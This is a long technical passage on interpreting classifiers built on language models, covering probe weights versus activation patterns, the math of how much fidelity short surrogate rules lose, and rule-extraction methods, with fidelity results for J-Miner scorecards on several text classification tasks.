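Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 measurements each, in which they knew where the signal was. The correlation between the true pattern and the weights of a logistic regression was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty on absolute values and 0.76 with a penalty on squares. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the weight vectors had large entries in a region with no signal, and these entries recurred so reliably across datasets that a significance test would have confirmed them. Sparse probes have the same problem, because the number of nonzero weights can be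 much smaller or larger than the number of coordinates that carry the signal.

The gap between a probe's weights and its activation pattern is just as wide in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, fitted 150 probes to hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where it had to answer at once, and the probes predicted which states would lead to the correct answer. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

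A pattern is easier to interpret than the weights, but it cannot replace them. In the example with s and d, a probe that used the pattern (1, 0) as its weights would be right 63% of the time instead of always. The pattern also gives little information about the probe. If the probe comes from a least-squares fit, the pattern Σw equals the covariance of each coordinate with the label, which anyone can compute without fitting a probe. The patterns that Mehrafarin and Konstas computed were likewise almost parallel to the difference between the two classes' average hidden states, with a median cosine of 0.99.

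Haufe and colleagues acknowledged other limits. If a probe leaves noise in its output, noisy coordinates also enter the pattern, so they suggested checking the probe's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. The method also can't separate things that occur together. If toxic comments contain more spelling mistakes, coordinates that track spelling will appear in the pattern even if the classifier ignores spelling. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the size of each entry because the penalty and correlations between sources can affect its sign. For a hidden state, the pattern is also a list of 1,024 numbers on unnamed axes.

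### Different weights with the same verdicts

Suppose two coordinates have equal values in every example. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) then all produce the same sum, and so the same verdict, on each example. But they contradict one another as reasons, because the second coordinate is irrelevant under the first set of weights, the only evidence under the second, and evidence against the label under the last.

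Two hidden coordinates are unlikely to be exactly equal, but whenever the hidden states do not span the whole space, adding to w any vector orthogonal to all of them leaves every output unchanged. If the SMS states spanned only 300 of their 1,025 dimensions, as supposed earlier, there would be 725 independent directions for such vectors. The weights can vary even more if only the labels must stay the same, because a label depends only on the sign of the sum. As long as no example lies exactly on the boundary, any small enough change to the weights preserves all the labels.

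A penalty on squared weights removes the ambiguity in the fit. For the two equal coordinates, it selects (0.5, 0.5), which has the smallest sum of squares among weights that add up to 1. But this choice reflects the penalty and the units, not the classifier. If the second coordinate's units change so that its values are ten times larger, the same penalty selects about (0.01, 0.1), and the second coordinate contributes 99% of the sum.

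Mehrafarin and Konstas measured how much the weights vary. They divided each task's questions into five parts and fitted the probe five times, leaving out a different part each time, so any two fits shared three quarters of their questions. For each probe, they compared the two least similar of its five weight vectors. The median cosine was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, an angle of roughly 34 degrees, while the cosine for the activation patterns stayed at 0.99. Replacing a quarter of the questions could therefore have noticeably changed the reasons a researcher read off the weights, even though the probes' scores hardly changed from part to part.

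At the last layer, the classifier's own weights explain the final step better than a fitted probe does, even if the probe agrees with them. But they are no easier to read than the probe's weights, and earlier layers have no such weights to use in place of a probe's.

Short rules are not unique either. The sentiment formula and the scorecard from *J-Miner* agreed on the example sentence, but they treat the word *bad* differently. A reader can see this difference and look for a sentence that would decide between them, which nobody can do by looking at two lists of 1,024 numbers.

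### The probe as a single variable

A defender of the probe can reply that these objections concern the list of numbers, and that a probe is one direction and one threshold. Rotating the axes changes the numbers that describe the direction, but not how the direction lies relative to the hidden states. The product t = w · h is a single number for each comment, so "toxic if t > −b" is a rule with one variable. It meets a budget of K = 1 and has perfect fidelity at the last layer. Researchers already treat directions as units, for example when they push a model's hidden states along one to change what the model writes.

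This is a fair description of the geometry, and it shows that counting weights is a poor measure of compactness. But people can follow a rule only if they know what its variable means. The obvious name for t here is "toxicity", which makes the rule "toxic if toxicity is high", and that is circular.

Suppose a faulty classifier labelled every comment about a certain football club toxic. A probe fitted to its verdicts would reproduce the fault, but the rule would still read "toxic if toxicity is high". That wording would be the same whatever the classifier had learned, so nobody could use it to find the fault. A rule over variables with independent names would need a new condition to capture the fault, and a moderator who saw the club's name in it would know that something was wrong. Gao and colleagues guarded against this circularity by barring task and label words from their rules.

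The objection no longer applies if someone fixes the direction and its name without using the verdicts. A researcher could write pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express contempt, subtract the average hidden state of the neutral sentences from that of the contemptuous ones, and call the result "contempt". Only the threshold would then need fitting. Matching 85% of the verdicts with "toxic if contempt is high" would be informative, because the rule could have matched only 55%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) follows this procedure for a different property, whether a model treats a prompt as a test. It computes its directions from 16 pairs of prompts, none of them from the four evaluation datasets, and uses random directions as a baseline.

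A variable can be more or less independent of the classifier's verdicts. A direction built from comments that people had labelled toxic would be independent of them, and a good match would show that the classifier had learned something close to the human notion, but not what that notion consists of. The word-named variables in *J-Miner* are only partly independent. The lens fixes the direction for a word like "hate" without using any verdicts, but the verdicts determine which words enter the rule. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, whereas 1,024 weights stored at four bits each take 4,096, so the verdicts can shape a variable chosen from a list much less than one fitted from scratch.

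Building a direction can also require knowing the right answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question by sorting the hidden states from the model's reasoning according to whether they led to the correct answer. When they turned a single hidden state towards that direction, Llama's accuracy without step-by-step reasoning rose from 46% to 85%. When they instead used one average direction per task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even on the questions included in the average. The separate directions clearly affect the model, but they provide no rule for a new question whose answer isn't already known.

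Their probes also give an idea of how much predictive power a probe can lose when it is fitted without labels from the task it is tested on. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On held-out questions from their own tasks, the probes averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. When they applied each probe to the other 24 tasks, the averages fell to 0.66 and 0.63.

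## How much fidelity a short rule must lose

Suppose a classifier's decision is exactly a weighted sum of named variables compared with a threshold. Keeping only K terms of the sum would give a shorter rule, but that rule would label some inputs differently. Under simple assumptions, the fraction of inputs labeled differently depends only on the correlation between the short sum and the full one.

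### From correlation to fidelity

Call the full sum the dense score and the shortened sum the short score. Assume that the two are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, which means that each follows a normal distribution around zero and so does every weighted sum of them. Each gives the label "toxic" when it is above zero. If their correlation is r, then

fidelity = 1 − arccos(r)/π.

This is Sheppard's formula, from the nineteenth century. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives a short geometric proof. Scaling both scores to a standard deviation of 1 changes no labels. The dense score is then a standard normal variable G, and the short score is rG + √(1 − r²) G′, where G′ is also standard normal and independent of G. If (G, G′) is drawn as an arrow from the origin of a plane, the dense score is its dot product with the fixed vector (1, 0), and the short score is its dot product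 with the fixed vector (r, √(1 − r²)). The angle between the fixed vectors is arccos(r).

The two dot products have different signs exactly when the line through the origin perpendicular to the arrow passes between the fixed vectors. Since the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, this happens with probability arccos(r)/π. For example, two scores with r = 0.71 are 45 degrees apart and have different signs on a quarter of all inputs.

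If the terms are uncorrelated, the squared correlation r² between the short and dense scores is the kept terms' share of the dense score's variance. The dropped terms add nothing to the covariance of the two scores, so the covariance equals the short score's variance. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives r = √(short variance / dense variance).

How much a short rule loses therefore depends on how evenly the terms share the variance. Take 1,024 uncorrelated variables of equal variance. In one case they all have the same weight, and in the other the i-th weight is proportional to 1/i. Keeping the largest terms gives the following fidelities:

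| Terms kept | Equal weights | Weights proportional to 1/i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 78.5% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 88.1% |
| 16 | 54.0% | 93.9% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 97.0% |
| 256 | 66.7% | 98.7% |

With equal weights, 16 terms are hardly better than tossing a coin. Read backwards, the formula gives the number of terms needed for a given fidelity:

| Fidelity | Share of variance needed | Terms, equal weights | Terms, weights proportional to 1/i |
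|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.5% | 98 | 1 |
| 75% | 50% | 512 | 1 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 927 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.6% | 999 | 24 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1,023 | 385 |

The last few points of fidelity require keeping nearly all of the variance, because dropping a small share d of it lowers fidelity by about √d/π. Dropping 1% of the variance loses 3.2 points, since even a small change can move inputs close to the threshold across it.

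If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, 54.0% is also the ceiling for decision trees and logical formulas over the same 16 variables. For any given values of those 16, the dense score follows a normal distribution centred on the short score, so the short score's sign is the best possible guess at the dense score's sign. Sixteen variables may also be too many for a reader. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological studies that put the number of interacting variables people can handle at four or five. With equal weights, five terms give 52.2%.

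The classifier decisions in *J-Miner* can't be equally weighted sums of this kind, at least not over uncorrelated variables. The 16-condition scorecards that Gao and colleagues fitted to layer 14 reached 83.0% to 89.0% on three tasks. If the formula applied to these scorecards, they would capture between 74% and 89% of the variance. Capturing that much would take 759 to 907 terms if all 1,024 had equal weights.

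### Correlated variables

Variables taken from text are usually correlated, because an angry comment tends to satisfy several conditions at once. The formula still holds, but r² is now the R² from regressing the dense score on the kept variables, which is the share of the score's variance that their best weighted sum explains. The regression gives the kept variables new weights, since each can stand in for some of the dropped ones.

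Even a weak correlation changes the numbers a lot. Suppose the 1,024 variables have equal weights and every pair has a correlation of c. The regression then gives

r² = K(1 + 1,023c) / (1,024(1 + (K − 1)c)).

For c = 0.1, 16 terms give 79.7% fidelity instead of 54.0%, and 79 terms are enough for 90%, compared with 927 for uncorrelated variables. The dense score has a large component that all the variables share, and a few of them are enough to estimate it. This seems to me the most likely reason short rules do as well as they do on real text.

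Correlation between inputs can also lower a short rule's fidelity. In Haufe and colleagues' example, the score x₁ − x₂ cancels a disturbance that both measurements share. If the signal and the disturbance are normal, with variances of 1 and 9, then x₁ alone explains only 10% of the score's variance and has a fidelity of 60.2%. Dropping x₂, which carries no signal, lowers fidelity by almost 40 points.

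Correlation makes it hard to choose which variables to keep. If the variables were uncorrelated, one could keep those with the largest contributions, but when they are correlated, the best set of 16 could be any of about 6 × 10³⁴ sets. Finding the best K terms for a regression is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but exact solvers have improved quickly. Vidal and Ferry report that a 2016 method found provably optimal sparse regressions with hundreds to a few thousand candidate variables, and that a 2026 GPU-based method handles up to 100,000.

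### Where the assumptions fail

The conditions in a surrogate rule are yes-or-no variables, which are not Gaussian, but a weighted sum of many such variables is still close to normal if no single weight dominates. The Berry–Esseen theorem, given in a textbook by O'Donnell (2021), bounds the difference. It applies here if each condition is coded as +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If no weight is larger than ε, the probability that the weighted sum, or score, falls below any given level differs from the normal value by at most 0.56ε. This bound is 1.75 percentage points for 1,024 equal weights and 14 points for 16. If the i-th weight is proportional to 1/i, the bound is 44 points, which is too loose to be useful.

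For equal weights, the formula is more accurate than the bound suggests. A majority vote among 5 of 15 such conditions agrees with the full vote on 70.7% of inputs, and the formula gives 69.6%. Servedio, in *Every Linear Threshold Function Has a Low-Weight Approximator*, gives an argument for half the votes that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The full vote overturns the first half's result only if the other half leans the opposite way, which has probability one half, and by a larger margin, which also has probability close to one half. So the fidelity is about 75%, as in the table.

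With weights proportional to 1/i, yes-or-no variables give higher fidelity than the formula predicts. The first variable alone has a fidelity of about 89% instead of 78.5%, because it always contributes its full weight in one direction or the other. For 16 terms the difference is small, about 95% instead of 93.9%.

Skewed classes are a more serious problem because they raise fidelity without improving the rule. Suppose a dense score has 1,024 equal terms, a short score keeps 64 of them, and each score labels 10% of comments toxic. The two agree on about 84% of comments, compared with 58.0% when the classes are balanced. But two labels assigned independently at these rates would agree on 82%, and a rule that always outputs "non-toxic" would agree with the dense score on 90%. The short score finds only 19% of the comments that the dense score labels toxic. Its fidelity is highest with a threshold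 5.1 standard deviations above the mean, where it would almost never output "toxic".

*On the Distribution of the Fourier Spectrum of Halfspaces* (2012) gives a lower bound for this situation. If both thresholds are θ standard deviations from the mean, the two scores disagree with probability at least

(arccos(r)/π) × e^(−θ²/(1 + r)).

For the 10% example this is 11%, while the actual disagreement is 16%. The toxicity test set is nearly balanced, with the more common verdict making up 57.2%. θ is about 0.18 there, so by the bound, the skew can reduce the disagreement by at most about 3% of its value.

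A trained classifier may also depart from the assumptions because its scores form two clumps far from the threshold, whereas Gaussian scores are concentrated near zero. Suppose the short score is always +0.95 or −0.95, and the dropped terms add normal noise that makes up 10% of the total variance. The noise changes the label only if it exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so the fidelity is 99.9%. With a Gaussian short score and the same 10% dropped, it is 89.8%. The formula therefore gives the exact loss for a Gaussian score, but not a lower bound on the loss for every classifier. If the scores are available, plotting them shows which case is closer.

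### Votes as logical formulas

A scorecard can state a majority vote of 15 conditions with 15 equal weights and a threshold. A logical formula for the same vote can be much longer. One standard form is an OR of conjunctions, each of which requires certain conditions to hold or not to hold. In that form, the vote needs one conjunction for each of the 6,435 possible sets of eight conditions.

None of the conjunctions can be dropped. When exactly eight conditions hold, the vote is "yes", so some conjunction must be true. If that conjunction didn't require all eight, one of them could be switched off and the conjunction would still be true with only seven votes, which is too few for a "yes". It must therefore require all eight, so each set of eight needs its own conjunction. The same reasoning applies to the "yes" leaves of a decision tree and, by symmetry, to the "no" leaves, so the smallest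 tree for the vote has 12,870 leaves.

Formulas that nest ANDs and ORs more deeply can be much shorter for large votes. Servedio cites a construction by Leslie Valiant whose size grows as n^5.3 for n conditions. Ignoring constant factors, the size is about 4 × 10¹⁰ for 101 conditions, compared with 2 × 10²⁹ conjunctions. For 15 conditions it is 1.7 million, so the construction doesn't help there. Servedio also shows that formulas with the same growth rate can approximate any weighted vote without negative weights to a fixed accuracy. Formulas this large are unreadable, so the result matters more for the theory of computation than for explanation.

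Some very small formulas, such as the sentiment formula from *J-Miner*, mention each condition only once, and no formula of this kind can express "at least two of a, b and c". Its outermost step would have to join one condition, say a, to a formula in the other two. If that step is an AND, the formula is false whenever a fails, even when b and c both hold. If it is an OR, the formula is true whenever a holds, even when b and c both fail. Using "not a" fails in the same way.

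The formula a AND (b OR c) agrees with the two-out-of-three vote on 7 of the 8 possible inputs and is wrong only when b and c hold without a. If variables can repeat, (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)) matches the vote exactly, with five mentions of variables.

A short formula for a long vote loses fidelity both because it drops conditions and because of its form. For the vote of 15, the best rule that uses only three conditions is a majority vote of those three. Its fidelity is 66.1%, so dropping the other 12 conditions loses 33.9 points. The formula a AND (b OR c), which mentions each condition only once, has a fidelity of 63.3%, a further loss of 2.8 points. A scorecard with the same three conditions would avoid only this further loss.

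### Average sensitivity and the size of trees

The tree for 15 votes is large because almost every condition can matter. *Average sensitivity* is a general measure of this. It is the number of conditions that would each change the label if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For a majority vote of n conditions, O'Donnell puts it at about √(2n/π). For 15 conditions, the average sensitivity is 3.14.

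For each input, a tree that reproduces a function exactly must test every condition whose flip would change the label, since it would otherwise give the same output before and after the flip. The average number of tests is therefore at least the average number of such conditions, called the average sensitivity, but this bound is weak for 15 votes.

A majority vote allows a stronger bound, because its average sensitivity also equals the average lead of the winning side. A tree uses only the votes it tests, and the untested ones split evenly on average, so the tested votes must account for the whole average lead. But m fair votes typically add up to only about √m in either direction. For 15 votes, the average lead is 3.14, so the average path must have at least 3.14² ≈ 9.9 tests. A tree with an average path of L tests has at least 2^L leaves, so this one needs more than 900; the true minimum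 is 12,870. For 1,023 votes, the average path needs about 650 tests.

These bounds apply to exact copies and assume that conditions behave like independent fair coins. In real text, most conditions are false most of the time, and nobody can switch *hate* off in a comment without changing other conditions. Average sensitivity is still useful for a trained classifier, because a small tree is unlikely to reproduce a decision that many small edits could reverse. But a measured value could not be converted into a number of leaves.

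### A few variables, or a vote

Equal weights and rapidly falling weights are the two basic cases for every weighted sum of independent yes-or-no conditions. In the proof, Servedio sorts the weights from largest to smallest and calculates the next weight's share of the remaining variance at each position.

If that share stays above a fixed level for long enough, the remaining variance shrinks geometrically and a rule can drop every variable after a certain point. As an extreme example, a weighted sum can compare two binary numbers if each digit counts twice as much as the next. The first seven digits of each number decide the comparison unless all seven pairs are equal, which happens one time in 128. So 14 variables give at least 99% fidelity, however long the numbers are.

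If the share instead falls below the level early, none of the remaining weights dominates the others. *Fooling Polytopes* (2018) calls the position where this first happens the *critical index*. The variables before it form a head, and once their values are fixed, the rest behave like a majority vote whose threshold depends on the head. In a toxicity classifier, the head might be a few slurs and threats, and a vote among hundreds of weak cues would decide the comments that contain none of them.

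*Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) states that every weighted sum with a threshold has a head of bounded size, and that once the head's values are set at random, the rest is either nearly constant or close to a sum without dominant weights. The paper extends this result from fair coins to other independent variables, provided that extreme values are not too common. *A Regularity Lemma, and Low-weight Approximators, for Low-degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas, Servedio and colleagues, 2009) proves a similar decomposition for scores that also contain products of conditions, such as *hate* and *viol* together. Such a score splits into a bounded number of cases, and in almost all of them no variable has a dominant influence.

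*Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2009) shows that a linear threshold function can always be approximated to error ε using a number of variables equal to the square of its average sensitivity times a fixed power of 1/ε. For a majority vote over n variables, the squared sensitivity is about 0.64n, so the theorem allows for keeping a constant fraction of the votes, and Diakonikolas and Servedio note that this many are necessary. For functions that are not thresholds of weighted sums, the number of variables needed can grow exponentially with the average sensitivity.

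A function with low average sensitivity can still need many variables to approximate closely. Diakonikolas and Servedio describe a function that outputs "no" unless a handful of variables are all true, in which case it takes a majority vote of 1/ε² other variables. The vote rarely takes place, so the average sensitivity stays small. But any approximation with an error below ε has to get most of these rare cases right, so it needs a number of variables proportional to 1/ε². A moderation model could work like this if it immediately approved most comments and weighed many cues only for the doubtful ones. A short rule would then have high fidelity overall but fail on the doubtful comments.

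We can't use these theorems to calculate how long a rule for a particular network must be, because their constants are far too large. For an error of 10%, Servedio's proof can drop the remaining weights only after about 2.5 million variables, but the toxicity classifier's hidden state has 1,024. Diakonikolas and Servedio's proof bounds the head by a power of 1/ε with an exponent of 576. The theorems also assume independent variables, and which of their two cases applies depends on the vocabulary, since a rotation can turn a single variable into an even vote. They do show that both kinds of classifier are possible, so researchers have to measure fidelity at several budgets, as Gao and colleagues did, to find out which kind they have.

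### Choosing terms at random

Another approach does not assume independence and works for any collection of inputs. Let the dense score be a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ with every xᵢ between −1 and 1, and let B be the sum of the weights' absolute values. The approach draws K terms at random, with replacement, choosing term i with probability |wᵢ|/B. Each draw adds (B/K)xᵢ to the short score, or subtracts it if wᵢ is negative.

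For every input, the short score averaged over the draws equals the dense score, and its variance is at most B²/K. At least one draw therefore has a mean squared error of at most B²/K over the whole collection. If B is small, a short approximation exists, however the variables are correlated.

An error in the score changes the label only if it is larger than the margin, which is the distance from the dense score to the threshold. For a margin of m, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a label change by e^(−Km²/(2B²)). Diakonikolas and Servedio's proof uses random draws of this kind and the fact that a sum without dominant weights is seldom close to its threshold.

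With 1,024 yes-or-no variables coded as ±1 and weights scaled so that their squares sum to 1, weights proportional to 1/i have B² = 34. An input one standard deviation from the threshold then keeps its label with at least 99% probability after 316 draws. Equal weights have B² = 1,024 and would need more than 9,000 draws, more than the number of terms. O'Donnell proves a stronger version in which one short sum is accurate on every possible input at once, but the number of draws is multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of variables. For the 1/i weights and an error of one standard deviation, this version requires about 140,000 draws.

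Drawing terms at random also takes more terms than choosing them deliberately. With the 1/i weights, the bound requires 343 draws to bring the mean squared error down to 10% of the variance, whereas keeping the 16 largest terms brings it down to 3.6%. For a trained network, a small B is good evidence that a short scorecard exists, but a large B doesn't rule one out, because correlated variables may allow it. B also has to be small relative to the margins, since multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies both by ten.

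### Rules for a single verdict

All of these losses apply to a rule that must cover every input. An explanation of a single verdict can be much shorter. Suppose a classifier labels comments "toxic" by a majority vote of 1,024 independent conditions, and 64 of them are known to hold for some comment. If the other 960 each hold with probability one half, the vote comes out "toxic" about 98% of the time, so those 64 conditions nearly settle the verdict. The best rule that uses only the same 64 conditions has a fidelity of about 58% across all comments, because only about half of them hold on a typical comment.

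Koriche and colleagues study local explanations of this kind, each a weighted sum of at most K conditions that must reproduce the model's output on the input being explained. Their *relevance error* measures how often the model's output differs on other inputs with the same weighted sum. Minimizing it for a neural network is believed to be harder than solving an NP-complete problem, so they instead minimize the fidelity error, which is the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output on inputs drawn near the original. They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^K times the fidelity error, where a larger σ keeps the drawn inputs closer to the original. For K = 16, this factor is about 2.2 at σ = 3 and 65,536 at σ = 0, where the inputs are drawn from the whole space.

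## How small rules are fitted, and what each step costs

The calculations above started from named variables with known weights, but in practice researchers have neither. They run the frozen classifier on a collection of inputs, record its decisions, choose some variables, and fit a tree, rule list or scorecard that predicts the decisions from those variables. Each step can lower fidelity.

### Querying the network

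A trained classifier can label any input, including inputs that nobody has collected. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN therefore samples inputs and queries the classifier for their labels as it grows a decision tree, as Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) note in *CORTEX*.

Trees benefit from extra labels because every split divides the examples among the branches. After five even splits, each branch has only 75 of the original 2,400 comments, which is very few for choosing a sixth test from thousands of candidates. An algorithm that can query the network can create more inputs that reach a given branch and have the network label them.

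TREPAN also splits on "m-of-n" conditions, which are met when at least m of n listed conditions hold (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026, *REASONX*). The majority vote of 15 conditions, which takes an ordinary tree 12,870 leaves, needs only one such test, which checks whether at least 8 of the 15 hold.

Creating new inputs is harder for text than for tables. A made-up loan applicant only requires drawing values such as age and income, although some combinations will be implausible. Words drawn at random don't make a comment, and a classifier's decision on them is poor evidence of how it classifies real comments. Gao and colleagues did not make up any texts for *J-Miner* and fitted their rules only to the classifier's decisions on the construction split.

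### A recent extractor

CORTEX applies the same method to tabular data and adds a correction for unequal class sizes. Kopanja and colleagues trained small neural networks on 70% of each of eight public datasets, used the networks to label the remaining data, and fitted trees to those labels. Each path from a tree's root to a leaf gives one if-then rule.

An ordinary tree gives a leaf the commonest label among the examples that reach it. CORTEX chooses the label with the lowest total cost of errors. By default, mistaking an example of class i for class j costs

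(Nᵢ + Nⱼ) / Nᵢ,

where Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic. Missing a toxic comment then costs 10, and wrongly flagging a harmless one costs 1.11. If 20 toxic and 80 non-toxic comments reach a leaf, the label "non-toxic" costs 200 and the label "toxic" costs 89, so CORTEX chooses "toxic".

State and colleagues define the fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same label as the leaf. In this example it is 20%, but it would have been 80% with the ordinary label. The correction lowers fidelity but helps find more of the rare class, which can be worthwhile because skewed classes inflate fidelity.

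Kopanja and colleagues compared CORTEX with TREPAN and four other extractors over 100 runs per dataset. The tree-based methods, including CORTEX, had the best fidelity. CORTEX generally produced fewer and shorter rules, averaging about 12 rules of four conditions each on a credit dataset. But slightly perturbing the inputs changed its outputs more often than those of the other trees. Another method, REFNE, allows at most three features per rule, and its rules left some inputs unlabeled.

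These fidelity figures may be too high, because Kopanja and colleagues fitted the surrogates to the networks' test data and appear to have scored them on the same data. The networks varied a lot in accuracy. On a 29-class abalone dataset, they were right only about 27% of the time, so a perfectly faithful set of rules would be wrong on nearly three quarters of the examples.

### Greedy and exact fitting

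The usual tree algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose the best test for the root, then for each branch, and never revise a choice. Vidal and Ferry report that several studies gained a few percentage points of accuracy on new data by optimizing the whole tree at once. The trees in those studies predicted gold labels, but the same algorithms work with verdicts instead.

Exact methods exist for other kinds of rule too. SLIM, which Vidal and Ferry describe in detail, fits scorecards by minimizing the number of errors plus a penalty for each variable used. It allows only whole-number weights from a chosen range, so a person can add them up without a calculator. CORELS fits rule lists, which apply a series of if-then rules in order, by finding the best ordering of a fixed collection of candidate rules. It can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but only a small number of variables.

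Vidal and Ferry also cover *decision diagrams*, which are trees whose branches can rejoin. For a majority vote of 15, a diagram only needs to track how many conditions have held and how many have failed so far. Each count can be anything from 0 to 7 before the result is settled, so 8 × 8 = 64 tests are enough. The tree for this vote is enormous because its branches can't rejoin, but even 64 tests are too many to follow comfortably.

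### Turning hidden states into conditions

The CORTEX experiments used datasets with named columns. A language model's hidden states have no named variables, so Gao and colleagues had to construct some before fitting a rule. They did this separately for each of the six fine-tuned Qwen classifiers.

They first score every token in the vocabulary at every position of the text, excluding the instructions and the final "Decision:". For layers 14 to 22 they use the Jacobian lens, which in the earlier experiment scored only the two label tokens at the end of the prompt. Layer 23 is the last, so its states go straight to the model's own normalization and output vectors.

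At each layer and position, they keep the three highest-scoring tokens and lowercase them. They discard single characters, words from the shared prompt such as *label* and *classifier*, and words that name the task or its labels. For toxicity, these include *toxic*, *toxicity* and *comment*.

Each remaining word becomes a yes-or-no condition on the whole text. The condition holds if the word ranked in the top three at least once, at any layer and position. In the sentiment sentence traced earlier, "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the condition *amazing* holds because the lens ranks that word near the top at "soooo". It would also have held if the word had ranked first at every position.

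A text of 50 tokens has 50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 places where a word can appear, and a film review of 400 tokens has 12,000. Longer texts therefore tend to satisfy more conditions whatever their content, and a scorecard cannot correct for this unless some of its conditions happen to correlate with length.

Gao and colleagues then drop every word whose condition holds in fewer than 72 of the 2,400 construction examples (3%). This leaves 521 to 6,550 candidates, depending on the task.

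### Ranking the candidates and fitting the rule

Gao and colleagues choose K of these candidates by comparing how often each condition holds under the two verdicts. The *trigger-rate gap* is |π₁ − π₀|, where π₁ is the share of inputs with verdict 1 for which the condition holds, and π₀ is the same share for verdict 0.

Suppose *hate* holds for 40% of the comments that the classifier calls toxic and 5% of the others, a gap of 35 points. The rule "toxic if *hate*" then matches 40% of the toxic verdicts and 95% of the non-toxic ones, for an average of 67.5%, or 50% plus half the gap. The only other rules possible with this one variable are the reverse, which averages 32.5%, and the two constant rules, which average 50%. So when both verdicts count equally, the candidate with the largest gap always gives the best one-variable rule.

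The ranking has no such guarantee for two or more variables, because it ignores overlap. Take six toxic comments and one non-toxic comment for which no condition holds:

| Condition | Toxic comments for which it holds | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| *hate* | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 67 points |
| *angry* | 2, 3, 4 | 50 points |
| *viol* | 5, 6 | 33 points |

The two top-ranked conditions, *hate* and *angry*, cannot distinguish comments 5 and 6 from the non-toxic one. The rule "toxic if *hate* or *viol*" gets all seven comments right, but selecting by rank would include *viol* only at K = 3.

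Once the K variables are chosen, Gao and colleagues fit a scorecard by logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. They weight errors on each verdict in inverse proportion to how common that verdict is, the same ratio as in CORTEX's default costs. This probably makes little difference here, because the verdicts are close to evenly split in all six tasks.

The resulting weights are easier to interpret than a dense probe's, which can be large for variables unrelated to the label. In the 16-variable scorecards for the six tasks, 95 of the 96 weights have the same sign as the variable's own association with the verdict, so a positive weight almost always means that the condition goes with label 1.

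For the alternative form of rule, Gao and colleagues search for the logical formula with the highest fidelity on the construction split. The formula can combine up to five of the 16 selected conditions with AND, OR and NOT, nested at most three deep, and can use each condition only once. As the previous section showed, such a formula cannot express even a two-out-of-three vote.

### Fidelity at different budgets

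The table gives the rules' fidelity on the test sets in percent, where K is the number of variables in the scorecard:

| Task | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 64 | Formula, up to 5 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 95.0 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Formality | 83.3 | 92.3 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Toxicity | 77.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 89.5 |
| IMDB | 76.0 | 81.7 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
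| Sentiment | 69.8 | 79.5 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
| Sarcasm | 58.3 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 69.3 |
| Mean | 76.7 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 86.0 |

A single condition reproduces 95% of the spam filter's decisions, while 64 conditions reproduce only 83% of the sarcasm classifier's. Spam messages tend to contain telltale words, and the 16 SMS variables include *click* and *cash*. A sarcastic headline can use the same words as a sincere one, which may be why the best single condition for the sarcasm classifier is only 3.5 points better than always guessing the more common verdict.

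Small differences within a row may not be meaningful. With 600 test inputs, a fidelity of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points at 95% confidence. The rise from 90.5% to 90.8% on toxicity is a net change of two comments.

The mean starts close to the theoretical case in which the i-th weight is proportional to 1/i, then falls further below it. With one variable it is 76.7%, compared with 78.5% in the theoretical case; with 16 it is 88.8%, compared with 93.9%; and with 64 it is 91.3%, compared with 97.0%. This could be because later words in the ranking mostly repeat earlier ones, or because the classifier depends on things that no collection of these conditions records, and the curve alone can't distinguish between the two.

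The recipe gives similar results for other classifiers. Gao and colleagues repeated it on four of the tasks (sentiment, formality, IMDB and toxicity) with two larger Qwen models and three models from other families. At K = 16 the averages over the four tasks are:

| Classifier | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 87.8% |
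| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86.4% |

Within the Qwen family, fidelity falls slightly as the model grows, mostly because it drops from 84.3% to 82.2% to 78.0% on sentiment. On toxicity, the largest of the three models has the highest fidelity. Three sizes and four tasks are too few to establish a trend, and all these models are small by current standards.

Results were mixed on tasks with more than two labels. A 16-variable scorecard matched 99.3% of verdicts when voice commands were sorted into three types and 86.3% when they were sorted into seven. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, it matched 66.0%, hardly better than a scorecard that used 16 ordinary words from the text.

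### Comparison with the dense probe

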